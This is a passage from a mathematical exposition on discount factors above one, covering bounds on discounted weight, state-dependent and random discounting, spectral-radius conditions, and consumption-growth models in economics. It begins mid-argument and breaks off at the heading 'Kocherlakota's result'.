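The right side goes to zero as m grows, and when the discount factors depend only on the date, the largest factor at each date is that date's factor, so the fourth assumption holds.

For a constant factor γ, the bound B is 1/(1 − γ), so 1 − 1/B equals γ. For the schedule that alternates between 1.02 and 0.95, the rate 1 − 1/B is 0.9847, close to the factors' geometric mean of 0.9844. But the B in front makes the inequality loose at first. The cumulative factor is below one after two steps, but the inequality guarantees this only after about 270.

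The converse also holds. Suppose no factor exceeds M, and any n successive factors multiply to at most q, where q is below one. Then the remaining weight is at most (1 + M + … + M^(n−1))/(1 − q) at every date. With M = 1.02, n = 2 and q = 0.969, this bound is again 65.2. A planner can therefore check for a common bound by looking for an n and a q below one that work at every date. No such pair exists for the weights 1/(t + 1)², because for any n, the product of n successive factors approaches one at later dates.

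Control theorists know this equivalence as a stability result. *Weighted summability criteria for stability and instability of discrete dynamics* (Găină, Lăzureanu and Lupa, 2026) traces the discrete version to Przyłuski and Rolewicz, who proved that a linear system decays exponentially, at one rate from every starting date, exactly when sums like S_t have a common bound. The discount schedule is the special case in which the system is a single number. The paper extends the theorem to slower decay by adding weights to the sum. For decay like a power of the date, the extra weight on date k is 1/(k + 1). With cumulative factors of 1/(t + 1)², the weighted sum is about 1.2 from date 0 and about 0.55 from date 9, and is never larger than at date 0. In terms of rewards, the values at all dates share one bound if the reward at date k is at most 1/(k + 1).

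In learning theory, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a related quantity, the ε-effective horizon, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a share ε of the remaining weight. With a constant factor of 0.95 and ε = 0.01, it is 90 steps at every date. By the inequality above, the share beyond h steps is at most (1 − 1/B)^h, so a common bound on the remaining weight also limits the effective horizon. On the alternating schedule, the next 298 steps always contain at least 99 percent of the remaining weight. If the factors themselves are bounded, a bounded effective horizon also implies a common bound on the remaining weight. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) relies on a bounded horizon to extend its results about a learning agent from constant factors to weights that decay faster than a geometric sequence.

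### Measuring values in units of the remaining weight

The same algebra turns a schedule with some factors above one into a schedule with none. Let v_t(s) = V_t(s)/S_t. Dividing the Bellman equation by S_t gives

v_t(s) = max over a of { (1/S_t) r(s, a) + (1 − 1/S_t) Σ p(s′ | s, a) v_(t+1)(s′) }.

Let S_t be the sum of the discount weights on rewards from time t onward, starting with a weight of 1 on the reward at time t, and suppose S_t never exceeds B. Dividing the value at time t by S_t gives a rescaled value v_t. This is a weighted average of today's reward and tomorrow's rescaled value, so it lies between the smallest and largest reward. The new discount factor is 1 − 1/S_t, which is at most 1 − 1/B. If the original factors alternate between 1.02 and 0.95, the new ones alternate between 0.98465 and 0.98410. The rescaling does not change the best policy.

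With these factors, the machine from the first section is still worth repairing whenever it is worn. A good machine has a value of 436.6 when the next factor is 1.02 and 421.7 when it is 0.95. Dividing these values by the remaining weights, 65.2 and 62.9, gives about 6.70 in both cases, close to the long-run average reward of 6.67 a day. Hutter includes this division in the definition of value so that values at different dates are comparable.

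The contraction argument also works for the rescaled problem. Changing the guess for tomorrow's rescaled values by at most d in every state changes today's by at most (1 − 1/B)d. An error in the guess at a distant date therefore shrinks as backward induction moves towards the present, even though a discount factor of 1.02 by itself would enlarge it.

Feinberg and Huang (2015), in *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs*, go further and make the factor constant. Their method extends a transformation that Arthur Veinott credited to Alan Hoffman. They use a discount factor of 1 − 1/B throughout and add a state in which the process stops and no further cost arises. At dates when the rescaled factor is smaller than the constant one, the process moves to the extra state with just enough probability to make up the difference. On the alternating schedule, the constant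 factor is 0.98465, and at every other date the process stops with a probability of about 1 in 1,800. Feinberg and Huang prove that the best actions are the same in both problems. If the date is part of the state, as in Carmon's method, their result covers any schedule with a common bound.

### Factors attached to transitions

If the factors depend on the transition, the fourth assumption no longer follows from the third. Suppose a process alternates between states A and B, with a factor of 2 when it leaves A and 0.25 when it leaves B. A full cycle then multiplies a reward by 0.5. The remaining weight is 6 starting from A and 2.5 starting from B, and all values are finite. But the largest factor available at each date is 2, so the product of these maxima doubles at every step. The fourth assumption fails because it multiplies factors from transitions that cannot follow one another.

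The third assumption is sufficient here. The proof of geometric decay applies to each trajectory separately, with S_t as the remaining weight on that trajectory, so the remainder in Chen and Allen's recursion still shrinks to zero at a common rate. The rescaling also works, because dividing the values in A by 6 and those in B by 2.5 changes the factor of 2 to 2 × 2.5/6, or about 0.83, and the factor of 0.25 to 0.25 × 6/2.5 = 0.6, both below one.

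Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, uses a similar observation to answer an older argument by Meyer and Epstein against factors above one. They assumed that a decision maker's utilities are bounded over every conceivable sequence of states and actions. If a state and action had a factor above one, repeating them before a sequence with non-zero utility would make its utility grow without limit, contradicting the assumption. Pitis replies that the repeated sequence may be impossible. A chess program need not evaluate a game in which White plays the same opening move forever. In the example, the process cannot leave A twice in a row. Pitis therefore drops the limit on single factors and requires only that what happens after n steps matters less and less as n grows.

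If transitions are deterministic and there are finitely many states, values are finite for every policy and all bounded rewards exactly when the discount factors around every cycle multiply to less than one. If a cycle's product is one or more, a policy that stays on it and collects a reward of 1 at each step has infinite value. For the converse, take any long path and remove a cycle whenever a state repeats. The remaining path has fewer steps than there are states, so its weight (the product of its discount factors) is bounded, and each removed cycle had multiplied the weight by a number below one. Only cycles that visit no state twice need checking, because all other cycles are made up of these.

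Suppose B can also lead to a third state C with a factor of 3, and C leads back to A with a factor of 0.1. The product around this new cycle is 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6, so values remain finite. The weight rises to 6 at C, and the total weight from A along this route is (1 + 2 + 6)/(1 − 0.6) = 22.5. If the factor from C to A were 0.2, the product would be 1.2 and values would be infinite.

The growth rate per step on a cycle is the geometric mean of its factors, which is 0.71 for the two-state cycle and 0.84 for the one through C. In max algebra, where taking the larger of two numbers replaces addition, the largest such mean is called the maximum cycle geometric mean (*On the max-algebraic core of a nonnegative matrix*, 2013). The n-th power of the matrix of factors in this algebra contains the greatest weight of any n-step path between each pair of states. According to *CSR expansions of matrix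 powers in max algebra* (2009), the maximum cycle mean is the ultimate growth rate of these powers. *Discrete max-plus spectral theory* bounds the greatest weight of an n-step path by a constant times the n-th power of the mean. If the mean is exactly one, the individual weights stay bounded but their sum is infinite, so finite values require a mean below one.

The rule covers every policy, including bad ones. If a cycle with a product above one brings only negative rewards, a policy that stays on it has a value of minus infinity, but the decision maker can avoid the cycle. If the next state or the factor is random, the expected product of the factors matters instead of the product along each path, as the next section explains.

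### Last dates and shrinking rewards

If the problem has a last date, values are finite for any non-negative factors, but the bound B can be very large. If the factor is 1.1 for 50 steps and zero afterwards, B is about 1,281. With 200 steps it is about two billion, and with about 7,400 steps it exceeds the largest number that double-precision arithmetic can represent.

A process can also end at an unknown date, when it reaches a terminal state. Chen and Allen include such problems in their framework by giving transitions into that state a factor of zero, but their third assumption excludes many of them. Suppose a machine breaks down for good with probability 0.1 at the end of each day, and the factor is 1 while it runs. The expected remaining weight is 10, so values are finite. However, the machine can run for any number of days, so no single B covers every trajectory and the assumption fails.

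Even with no last date, values stay finite under large discount factors if rewards shrink fast enough. If the largest possible reward at date t is R_t in absolute value, the value at date 0 is finite whenever the sum of Γ(0, t)R_t is. A factor of 1.05 at every step with rewards that shrink by 10 percent a step has the same effect as a constant factor of 0.945, and a first reward of 1 gives a total of about 18.2. The factors can even grow without limit. If γ_t = t, the cumulative factor at date t is t!, and rewards of at most 1/(2^t t!) are worth no more than 2 in total. Lattimore and Hutter also allow weights with an infinite sum, including no discounting at all, but only in environments where expected rewards fall towards zero. Economists rely on the same effect when utility shrinks as consumption grows, which a later section covers.

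A change of units often shows whether rewards shrink fast enough. If some q below one and positive units u_t satisfy γ_(t+1)u_(t+1) ≤ q·u_t at every date, and no reward at date t exceeds u_t, then no value at date t exceeds u_t/(1 − q). The remaining weight can serve as the unit, but other units can work when it has no bound. For Popa and colleagues' schedule with c = 0.3, the units can be u_t = 1 at odd dates and u_t = e^(t+1) at even dates. In these units, every factor (2.2, 0.04, 16.4, 0.005 and so on) becomes 0.3e, or about 0.815, and rewards of at most 1 stay at most 1. Feinberg and Huang's theorem allows such units if none is smaller than 1, so it covers this schedule even though the remaining weight has no common bound.

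### Comparing plans when the sums are infinite

Two plans can sometimes be ranked even when both have infinite value. On the schedule 1 − 1/(t + 1)², the machine's owner gets infinite value whether they repair a worn machine or run it forever. Repairing falls behind by 4 on the first day but is ahead from the second day on. Its expected lead then grows by at least half a unit a day, so repairing is clearly better.

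The general criterion is overtaking. One stream of rewards is at least as good as another if, for every ε > 0, its running total is eventually never more than ε behind. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) gives an undiscounted example, adapted from Denardo and Miller, in which no policy is optimal by this criterion. One action leads to the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other to c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …, where c is strictly between 0 and 2. If c is 1, the first stream leads by 1 after an odd number of steps and trails by 1 after an even number. The lead alternates for every such c, so neither stream is at least as good as the other.

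Average overtaking, which Jonsson credits to Veinott, settles the example by averaging the lead over time. The average lead of the first stream is 1 − c, so the first action is better if c is below 1. Comparing long-run average rewards makes both actions equally good however large c is, because rewards on finitely many dates don't change a long-run average.

Jonsson asks whether other rankings could do as well, and considers rankings that meet five conditions. These include that improving a stream at any one date makes it better, that swapping the rewards of two dates makes no difference, and that delaying two streams by one step behind the same first reward does not change their order. Jonsson proves that if a stationary policy is best among stationary policies under such a ranking, it is also best among them by average overtaking. Even for streams of zeros and ones, nobody can explicitly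 define a ranking that satisfies the first two conditions and compares every pair. Average overtaking does compare any two streams that come from stationary policies in a problem with finitely many states and actions.

These results are for undiscounted problems, and averaging fails if the factors stay above one. In Jonsson's example with c = 1 and a factor of 1.01 at every step, the first action trails by 2.7 after 100 steps and leads by 2.7 after 101. After 1,000 steps the lead swings by more than 20,000 from one step to the next, and the average lead also swings more and more widely. The first action looks better if the comparison stops at an odd date and the second if it stops at an even date, so the planner's choice of last date determines the ranking.

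## Random and state-dependent factors

A known schedule of discount factors gives a reward at a given date a single weight, but if the factors are random, the weight depends on the path they take. The value of a policy is then an average over all paths, and whether that average is finite depends on both how often high factors occur and how long they last.

### Eventual discounting

Suppose the economy is in one of finitely many states and moves from state i to state j with probability P(i, j). The discount factor for the coming step is γ(i) in state i, so the decision maker knows it before acting but does not know the later ones. The expected weight on a reward n steps ahead is the expected product of the next n discount factors.

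Stachurski and Zhang (2020), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, require only that for some n the expected product of the first n discount factors is below one from every starting state. They call this condition eventual discounting. A constant factor below one meets it at n = 1. If the factors are independent draws from the same distribution, the expected product is the nth power of the average factor, so the condition holds exactly when the average is below one. For example, a factor that is 3 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise meets the condition, because its average is 0.9.

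For other chains, the test uses the matrix A whose entry in row i and column j is γ(i)P(i, j). Since probabilities sum to one, row i of A sums to γ(i). Row i of A² sums to

γ(i) Σ P(i, j) γ(j),

where the sum runs over j. This is the expected product of the next two factors. Each further multiplication by A adds a step, because the chain's future depends only on its current state, so the row sums of Aⁿ are the expected products of n factors. Let r_n be the largest of them. Eventual discounting means that r_n is below one for some n.

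Eventual discounting holds exactly when the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below one. The spectral radius equals the limit of r_n^(1/n) as n grows, so if it is below one, r_n shrinks to zero and is below one for some n. Conversely, suppose that r_n = c < 1 for some n. Wherever the chain is after n steps, the expected product of the next n factors is at most c, so the expected product of kn factors is at most c^k. If the number of steps m is not a multiple of n, there are fewer than n leftover steps, and they multiply this bound by at most a constant. The limit of r_m^(1/m) is therefore at most c^(1/n), which is below one.

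In that case the sum I + A + A² + … converges to (I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, and the row sums of this inverse are the expected remaining weights. If the spectral radius is one or more, rewards that never drop below some positive number have infinite expected value from at least one starting state. If every state can be reached from every other, the value is infinite from all of them.

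### Two factors that persist

Suppose the factor is either 0.95 or 1.02, and each value lasts into the next step with probability q. The rows of A are then (0.95q, 0.95(1 − q)) and (1.02(1 − q), 1.02q). For every q below one, the chain spends half its time at each value, so the long-run average factor is 0.985. But the eigenvalues λ solve

λ² − 1.97qλ + 0.969(2q − 1) = 0,

and they depend on q. Setting λ = 1 gives 0.031 − 0.032q = 0, so the spectral radius reaches one at q = 0.96875.

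| q | Average run at one value | Spectral radius | Expected remaining weight at 0.95 | Expected remaining weight at 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 0.984 | 62.9 | 65.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.985 | 64.3 | 69.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.990 | 80.5 | 112.3 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 0.995 | 130.8 | 247.5 |
| 0.96875 | 32 steps | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1.011 | Infinite | Infinite |

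With q = 0 the factors alternate, and the weights are those of the alternating schedule in the last section.

Persistence raises expected products because high factors tend to multiply other high factors. The expected product of two successive factors is the square of their average plus their covariance, which here is 0.970225 + 0.001225(2q − 1). At q = 0.9 the covariance adds only about 0.001, but the effect compounds. Fifty steps at 1.02 multiply a reward by 2.69 and fifty at 0.95 multiply it by 0.08, for an average of 1.38, whereas fifty steps at the average factor, 0.985, multiply it by 0.47. Long runs of the high factor raise the average more than long runs of the low one reduce it, because a product can grow without limit but cannot fall below zero.

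If the process stays in the state with discount factor 1.02 with probability q at each step, the paths that stay there for n steps contribute (1.02q)ⁿ to the expected weight from that state. These paths alone make the value infinite once q reaches 1/1.02, or about 0.980. The actual threshold is lower because paths that leave the state can return to it.

These paths are rare. At q = 0.99, almost every path spends half its time at each value in the long run, so its weight shrinks by 1.6 percent a step, as on the alternating schedule. If both values are equally likely at the start, the median weight on a reward 1,000 steps ahead is about 0.00000015, but the expected weight is more than 42,000. A planner who simulated the process would find a finite total on every path and could miss that the expected total is infinite.

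Chen and Allen's assumptions limit the total weight on each trajectory. They exclude the example for every q above zero, because the discount factor stays at 1.02 forever on one possible trajectory. Eventual discounting allows that trajectory if it is unlikely enough.

### Which results survive

To put the chain into a decision problem, add the economy's state i to the system's state s. If actions do not affect the economy, the Bellman equation is

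V(s, i) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ(i) Σ p(s′ | s, a) P(i, j) V(s′, j) },

where the sum runs over s′ and j. Stachurski and Zhang prove that eventual discounting and bounded rewards recover the main results for a constant factor below one. Every policy has a finite value, and the best value is the only bounded solution of the Bellman equation. Some policy is optimal, and a policy is optimal exactly when it picks a maximising action in every state. Repeated updates converge to the best value from any bounded guess, and so does policy iteration, which alternates between valuing a policy and improving it. (With infinitely many states, they also need some continuity.)

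The optimal policy depends on the economy's state but not on the date. Suppose the machine owner's discount factor is either 0.5 or 0.9 and stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.9. The owner should repair a worn machine when the factor is 0.9 and run it when the factor is 0.5, though running is only slightly better in the second case (10.74 against 10.66). Sargent and Stachurski simulate a firm that orders stock while interest rates vary. Its inventories trend up when rates fall and down when they rise, because high rates tend to persist, which makes future sales worth less.

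The proof for a constant factor relied on every update shrinking the largest gap between two guesses. With the factors 0.95 and 1.02, one update can widen that gap. If two guesses differ by 1 in every state, their updates can differ by 1.02 in states where the factor is 1.02. At q = 0.9, the gap can grow from 1 to 1.046 after five updates, and it is not guaranteed to fall below 1 until the thirteenth, when it is at most 0.9975. In general, n updates multiply the largest gap by at most r_n.

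Banach's theorem therefore applies to thirteen updates taken together and gives exactly one function V that they leave unchanged. Updating V once produces another function with the same property, which must be V itself, so V solves the Bellman equation. In the long run, the error shrinks by about 1 percent per update, the rate that the spectral radius implies.

### Toda's proof with several distances

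*Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting* (Toda, 2021) uses a separate distance for each state of the economy, which removes the need to find the right number of updates. Let d_i be the largest gap between two guesses when the economy is in state i, and let d be the list of these gaps. A gap of d_j tomorrow can change today's value in state i by at most γ(i)P(i, j)d_j, so after one update the gaps are at most Ad. With q = 0.9, the gaps (1, 1) become at most (0.95, 1.02) after one update and (0.909, 1.033) after two.

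Perov's theorem then replaces Banach's. Start from any guess and let d be the gaps between it and its first update. The next update moves the values by at most Ad, the one after by at most A²d, and so on. All the moves together come to at most

(I + A + A² + …)d = (I − A)⁻¹d,

which is finite because the spectral radius is below one. The updates therefore settle down to a limit, and the limit is a fixed point. If there were two fixed points with gaps e between them, n updates would leave both unchanged, so e would be at most Aⁿe. Since Aⁿ shrinks to zero, e is zero and the two are the same.

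A single distance also works if gaps are measured in different units at each discount factor. At q = 0.9, the unit at the factor 1.02 is 1.42 times as large as the unit at 0.95, a ratio that comes from the eigenvector of A for its largest eigenvalue. With these units, every update shrinks the largest gap by at least 1 percent. Dividing by the remaining weight S_t served the same purpose for known schedules.

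Toda's matrix also allows a factor that depends on both the old state and the new one. This covers asset pricing, where the factor for a payment usually depends on the state in which the payment arrives. Suppose an asset pays a dividend that grows by a factor G(i, j) when the economy moves from i to j, and the market factor for that move is m(i, j). Let v be the list of price-dividend ratios, one for each state. Since today's price is the expected discounted value of tomorrow's price plus tomorrow's dividend,

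v = Bv + B1, where B(i, j) = P(i, j) m(i, j) G(i, j)

and 1 is a column of ones. Toda proves that the ratios are finite if and only if the spectral radius of B is below one, provided that the chain can get from every state to every other. One direction follows from the contraction argument, which gives v = (I − B)⁻¹B1. For the other, take the row of positive numbers u for which uB = ρu, where ρ is the spectral radius. Multiplying the equation for v by u gives (1 − ρ)uv = uB1. The right side is positive and so is uv, so ρ must be below one.

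With the two-state factors, q = 0.9 and a constant dividend, the price is 79.5 times the dividend when the factor is 0.95 and 111.3 times when it is 1.02. If the dividend grows by 1 percent a step, the spectral radius rises to 0.9998 and the price-dividend ratios rise to about 3,300 and 4,600. At 1.1 percent growth the price is infinite. When the spectral radius is close to one, a small change in assumed growth can greatly change a long-lived asset's price.

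### Published models with factors above one

Macroeconomists use discount factors above one to study what happens when a central bank cannot cut its interest rate any further. A temporary rise in the factor makes households want to save more at any given rate. The central bank responds by cutting its rate until it reaches zero, which these models treat as the floor.

Christiano, Eichenbaum and Rebelo used such a shock in 2011 to study how much government spending raises output. As Stachurski and Zhang describe it, the factor starts at 1.02, stays there with probability p each period, and otherwise drops for good to a value below one. The eigenvalues of A are then the low factor and 1.02p, so the condition holds when 1.02p is below one, or p is below about 0.980. In the model, p is at most 0.82, so 1.02p is at most about 0.836. The long-run average of the factors would be misleading here.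 It is below one for every p below one, because the factor is certain to drop eventually, yet at p = 0.99 values starting from the high factor would be infinite.

Other models let the discount factor vary around a mean, with each period's deviation equal to a fraction of the last one plus a random shock. Hubmer, Krusell and Smith use such a process to explain US wealth inequality. Nakata, and later Hills, Nakata and Schmidt, use one to study policy near the zero lower bound on interest rates. Stachurski and Zhang computed the spectral radius for each model after replacing the continuous process with a finite grid, as in the original models.

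| Model | Mean factor | Fraction of deviation carried over | Size of shocks | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubmer, Krusell and Smith | 0.944 | 0.992 | 0.0006 | 0.9469 |
| Nakata | 0.995 | 0.85 | 0.00395 | 0.9953 |
| Hills, Nakata and Schmidt | 0.99875 | 0.85 | 0.0062 | 0.9996 |

All three pass, the last one narrowly. The discount factor of Hills, Nakata and Schmidt is above one almost half the time before it is put on a grid. If the factor were constant at its mean, a permanent income of 1 would be worth 800, while a spectral radius of 0.9996 corresponds to a value of about 2,500.

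If the logarithm of the factor follows this kind of process, there is a formula. Let the log factor have mean μ, let a fraction φ of each deviation carry over, and let the shocks be normal with standard deviation σ. A shock ε adds ε to the current log factor, φε to the next, φ²ε to the one after, and ε/(1 − φ) in all. Over n steps the sum of the log factors is therefore normal with mean about nμ and variance about nσ²/(1 − φ)². The expected value of e to the power of a normal variable is e to the power of its mean plus half its variance, so the expected product grows or shrinks per step by a factor of

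exp(μ + σ²/(2(1 − φ)²)).

Stachurski and Zhang evaluate this for μ = −0.05, which corresponds to a typical factor of 0.951. With σ = 0.02, the result is 0.970 at φ = 0.90 and 0.981 at φ = 0.92. At φ = 0.94 it is 1.006, so eventual discounting fails even though the typical factor is below one. Reducing the volatility σ to 0.01 while keeping φ = 0.94 lowers the result to 0.965, which restores eventual discounting.

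The spectral radius depends on how finely the process is discretized. In the failing case, it is 1.001 on a grid of 10 points and 1.005 on a grid of 200. A slightly less persistent process could have a spectral radius above one in its continuous form but below one on the coarse grid, so a result close to one should be checked on a finer grid.

Some models avoid the problem by applying the shock to the weight itself. In work by Primiceri, Schaumburg and Tambalotti, among others, the weight on date n is bⁿZ_n, where b is a constant and Z_n is a random shock. The one-step factor is bZ_(n+1)/Z_n, which can be far above one, but multiplying the factors together cancels every shock except the first and last. So if the shocks stay between two positive bounds, eventual discounting holds exactly when b is below one, however persistent the shocks are.

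Stachurski and Zhang also found a published model that fails their test. Albuquerque, Eichenbaum, Luo and Rebelo explain high stock returns with shocks to people's discount factors, in a model where lifetime utility is not a sum of discounted rewards. The test for such preferences multiplies a power of each discount factor by the return on wealth. With the published parameters, the power is about 3.2, which magnifies the shocks. Using 100,000 simulated paths, Stachurski and Zhang estimated a growth factor of 1.004 per period over 100 periods and 1.013 over 1,000. The household's problem may still have a solution, as Albuquerque and colleagues assumed, because Stachurski and Zhang have not proved that their condition is necessary for these preferences.

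### What random rates do to the long-run rate

When the factors come from interest rates, the expected weights eventually change as they would under a constant interest rate of 1/ρ − 1, where ρ is the spectral radius. Factors of 0.95 and 1.02 correspond to rates of 5.3 and −2.0 percent, which average 1.7 percent. The long-run rate is 1.5 percent at q = 0.5, 1.0 percent at q = 0.9 and −1.1 percent at q = 0.99. It falls further below the average as the rates become more persistent.

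Masoliver (2018), in *The value of the distant future*, gives the formula for the Vasicek model. With normal level θ, speed κ and shocks of size σ, the long-run rate is

θ − σ²/(2κ²).

This is the continuous-time version of the formula for log factors, with −θ in place of μ and κ in place of 1 − φ. Slower return to the normal level and larger shocks both lower the long-run rate, which can be negative even when the normal level is positive.

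Masoliver estimated the parameters for the 14 countries whose real rates Perelló and colleagues had studied. In nine of them the long-run rate is positive, averaging 2.1 percent, compared with an average historical rate of 2.7 percent. The lower rate almost doubles the weight of a benefit a century away, from 6.7 to 12.2 percent. Masoliver takes this as support for the low rate of 1.4 percent in Nicholas Stern's 2006 report on climate change, against the 4 percent that William Nordhaus argued for. The estimate lies between the two, closer to Stern's.

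The other five countries (Italy, Chile, Germany, Spain and Japan) have negative long-run rates. Spain's real rate averaged 5.7 percent, but its deviations took about 17 years to fade, so the formula gives a long-run rate of −6.4 percent. Germany's long-run rate is −160 percent, which is unusable for planning. It results from fitting a bell curve with a fixed spread to a record that includes hyperinflation. The correction depends on the square of σ/κ, so a few extreme years can dominate it.

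Masoliver's estimates also leave out the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk. Including it would add λσ/κ to the long-run rate, where λ is the extra return per unit of risk. The long-run rate would then be above the average rate if λ is more than σ/(2κ).

Values can be infinite even when every interest rate is positive. Masoliver considers a model in which the rate changes by random percentages and has no normal level to return to. If the random changes are large enough relative to the trend, the expected weight on distant dates levels off at a positive number. In the borderline case it falls in proportion to 1/√t, whose sum is infinite. A permanent income therefore has infinite value in both cases, as it did on the schedule 1 − 1/(t + 1)², even though every factor is below one. By contrast, in a model where positive rates do return to a normal level, the long-run rate is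 positive, though below the average rate.

### When actions affect the factor

Sargent and Stachurski let the discount factor depend on the current state, the action and the next state. Each stationary policy then has its own matrix, whose entries are the discount factors times the transition probabilities under that policy. They prove that if every policy's matrix has a spectral radius below one, the Bellman equation has a unique solution and some stationary policy is optimal.

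Checking each action separately is not enough. Suppose the decision maker can choose the probability q that the discount factor stays the same, with q either 0.9 or 0.99 while the factor is 0.95, and either 0.9 or 0.95 while it is 1.02.

| Persistence of 0.95 | Persistence of 1.02 | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.962 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.981 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.990 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.002 |

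The last policy gives infinite values, although each of its two choices also appears in a policy with finite values. Leaving the low discount factor fairly quickly keeps values finite only if the high factor does not last too long.

The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, but there is no need to go through them all. One can instead look for the largest expected remaining weight μ(x) that any policy can reach from each state x. It satisfies

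μ(x) = max over a of { 1 + Σ q(y | x, a) μ(y) },

where q(y | x, a) is the factor times the probability of moving from x to y under action a. Feinberg and Huang call a problem transient if one constant bounds the expected weight under all stationary policies, and they show that this holds exactly when a suitable bounded μ exists. (Their version also allows units that differ between states.)

When minimising costs that are never negative, it can be enough for one policy to have a finite value, since policies with infinite cost can be avoided. Jasso-Fuentes, Menaldi and Prieto-Rumeau (2020), in *Discrete-Time Control with Non-Constant Discount Factor*, study this case for discount factors from zero to one, inclusive, that depend on the state and action. A factor of zero stops the process, and a factor of one can represent an instantaneous transition, such as a controller switching a system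 to a different mode.

Under some continuity conditions, a stationary policy is optimal if at least one policy has bounded costs and does not stay too long in states where the discount factor is close to one. It is enough that, under this policy, from any state with a factor above some β below one, the process has a probability of at least ε of being in a state with a factor of β or less n steps later. The expected time until it reaches such a state is then at most n/ε, however close to one the factors are before that, so discounting occurs often enough to keep the total cost finite. The optimal cost is the smallest non-negative solution of the Bellman equation.

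### Survival and offspring

If the factor in a state is below one, the numbers q(y | x, a) sum over y to less than one, and the shortfall can be treated as the probability that the process stops. If the factor is above one, they sum to more than one and cannot be probabilities, but they can be treated as average numbers of offspring. Feinberg and Huang use this equivalence to connect variable factors with branching processes, in which each individual leaves a random number of successors of various types.

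In the two-state example with q = 0.9, an individual of the first type leaves on average 0.855 successors of its own type and 0.095 of the second. An individual of the second type leaves on average 0.102 of the first type and 0.918 of its own. The expected weight n steps ahead is the expected size of the nth generation. The expected total number of individuals, including the first, is 80.5 if the line starts with the first type and 112.3 if it starts with the second. If the spectral radius is one or more, the expected total is infinite. According to Feinberg and Huang, researchers have used models like this in marketing and population genetics.

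The two readings can also be combined. A problem whose discount factor varies up to a maximum of 1.02 has the same values as one with a constant factor of 1.02 in which the process sometimes stops. When the original factor is 0.95, the process continues to the next step with probability 0.95/1.02, or about 0.931. Values can therefore be finite under a constant factor above one if the process stops often enough.

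Feinberg and Huang turn every transient problem into an ordinary one with a constant discount factor below one. The method is the same as for known schedules, except that μ(x) replaces the remaining weight S_t, and K, the largest value of μ, replaces the bound B. Because μ differs between states, the transition probabilities also change. The new probability of moving from x to y is q(y | x, a)μ(y)/μ(x), divided by the new constant factor 1 − 1/K.

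At q = 0.9 the new constant factor is 0.9911, and the economy spends more time in the state that had the factor 1.02. It stays there with probability 0.926 instead of 0.9. From the other state it moves there with probability 0.134 instead of 0.1, and stops with probability 0.004.

The reduction also shows that some stationary policy does as well as any policy that randomises or depends on the past, because this is true of the ordinary problem.

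In reinforcement learning, White's 2017 framework assigns each transition a discount factor between zero and one, and most factors can equal one. White assumes that the chain under a given policy keeps visiting all its states and sometimes makes a transition with a factor below one. These assumptions ensure that the spectral radius is below one.

Pitis requires events n steps ahead to count for less and less as n grows, which allows factors above one. If expected weights measure how much events count, then in a problem with finitely many states this condition is equivalent to the spectral radius condition for each stationary policy, since the row sums of Aⁿ shrink to zero exactly when the spectral radius is below one. The two-state example therefore meets Pitis's condition at q = 0.9 but not at q = 0.99, and it falls outside White's framework at both values.

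## Growing consumption and utility discount factors above one

A discount factor of 1.02 at every step gives a constant reward infinite value. But if the factor applies to the utility of someone whose consumption grows by 3 percent a year, total discounted utility can be finite, and the interest rate can be well above zero. This is possible because consumption growth makes the discount factor on goods lower than the one on utility.

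### Utility, goods and growth

A consumer who eats c_t at date t values the whole plan at

u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …

Economists often use the utility function

u(c) = c^(1−σ)/(1−σ),

with ln c in its place when σ = 1. An extra unit of consumption is then worth c^(−σ). If σ is 3, someone who consumes twice as much gets an eighth as much from one more unit. The number σ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. A higher σ makes the consumer less willing to gamble a given percentage of their consumption, and that willingness does not depend on how rich they are.

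Suppose consumption grows by a factor g each year, and the consumer can lend a small amount x at the real rate r. Lending costs c^(−σ)x in utility today. Next year it brings (1 + r)x, and each unit is then worth β(gc)^(−σ) in today's utility. On the best plan, lending slightly more or less cannot help, so the cost equals the gain and

1 + r = g^σ/β.

The factor on goods is therefore βg^(−σ), which falls as growth rises.

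Utility at date t is u(c₀) multiplied by g^((1−σ)t). Lifetime utility is therefore u(c₀) times a geometric series whose ratio is βg^(1−σ), and it is finite exactly when

βg^(1−σ) < 1.

With log utility, the condition is β < 1. The ratio also equals g/(1 + r), so lifetime utility is finite exactly when the interest rate exceeds the growth rate.

| β | g | σ | Factor on goods | Interest rate | βg^(1−σ) | Lifetime utility |
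|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.03 | 3 | 0.933 | 7.1% | 0.961 | Finite |
| 1.02 | 1.03 | 1 | 0.990 | 1.0% | 1.020 | Infinite |
| 0.99 | 1.03 | 0.5 | 0.975 | 2.5% | 1.005 | Infinite |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 2 | 1.031 | −3.0% | 1.010 | Minus infinity |
| 0.97 | 0.98 | 2 | 1.010 | −1.0% | 0.990 | Finite |

In the first row, β is 1.02 and the interest rate is 7.1 percent. When σ is above one, utility is negative and rises toward zero as consumption grows. In this row, its distance from zero shrinks by 5.7 percent a year, which more than offsets the 2 percent a year added by β, so total discounted utility is finite. At this growth rate and σ, the total is finite for any β below about 1.061. When σ is below one, utility has no upper bound, and growth increases the total. In the third row, the total is infinite even though β is below one.

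The fourth row has a β below one and an interest rate of −3.0 percent. When the economy is shrinking, people want to carry goods into the future, even at a loss. But if consumption shrinks by 2 percent forever, lifetime utility in this row is minus infinity, so the row can only describe a temporary decline. If β is 0.97 in the same economy, the interest rate is −1.0 percent, which can last forever because it is above the growth rate.

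### Kocherlakota's result

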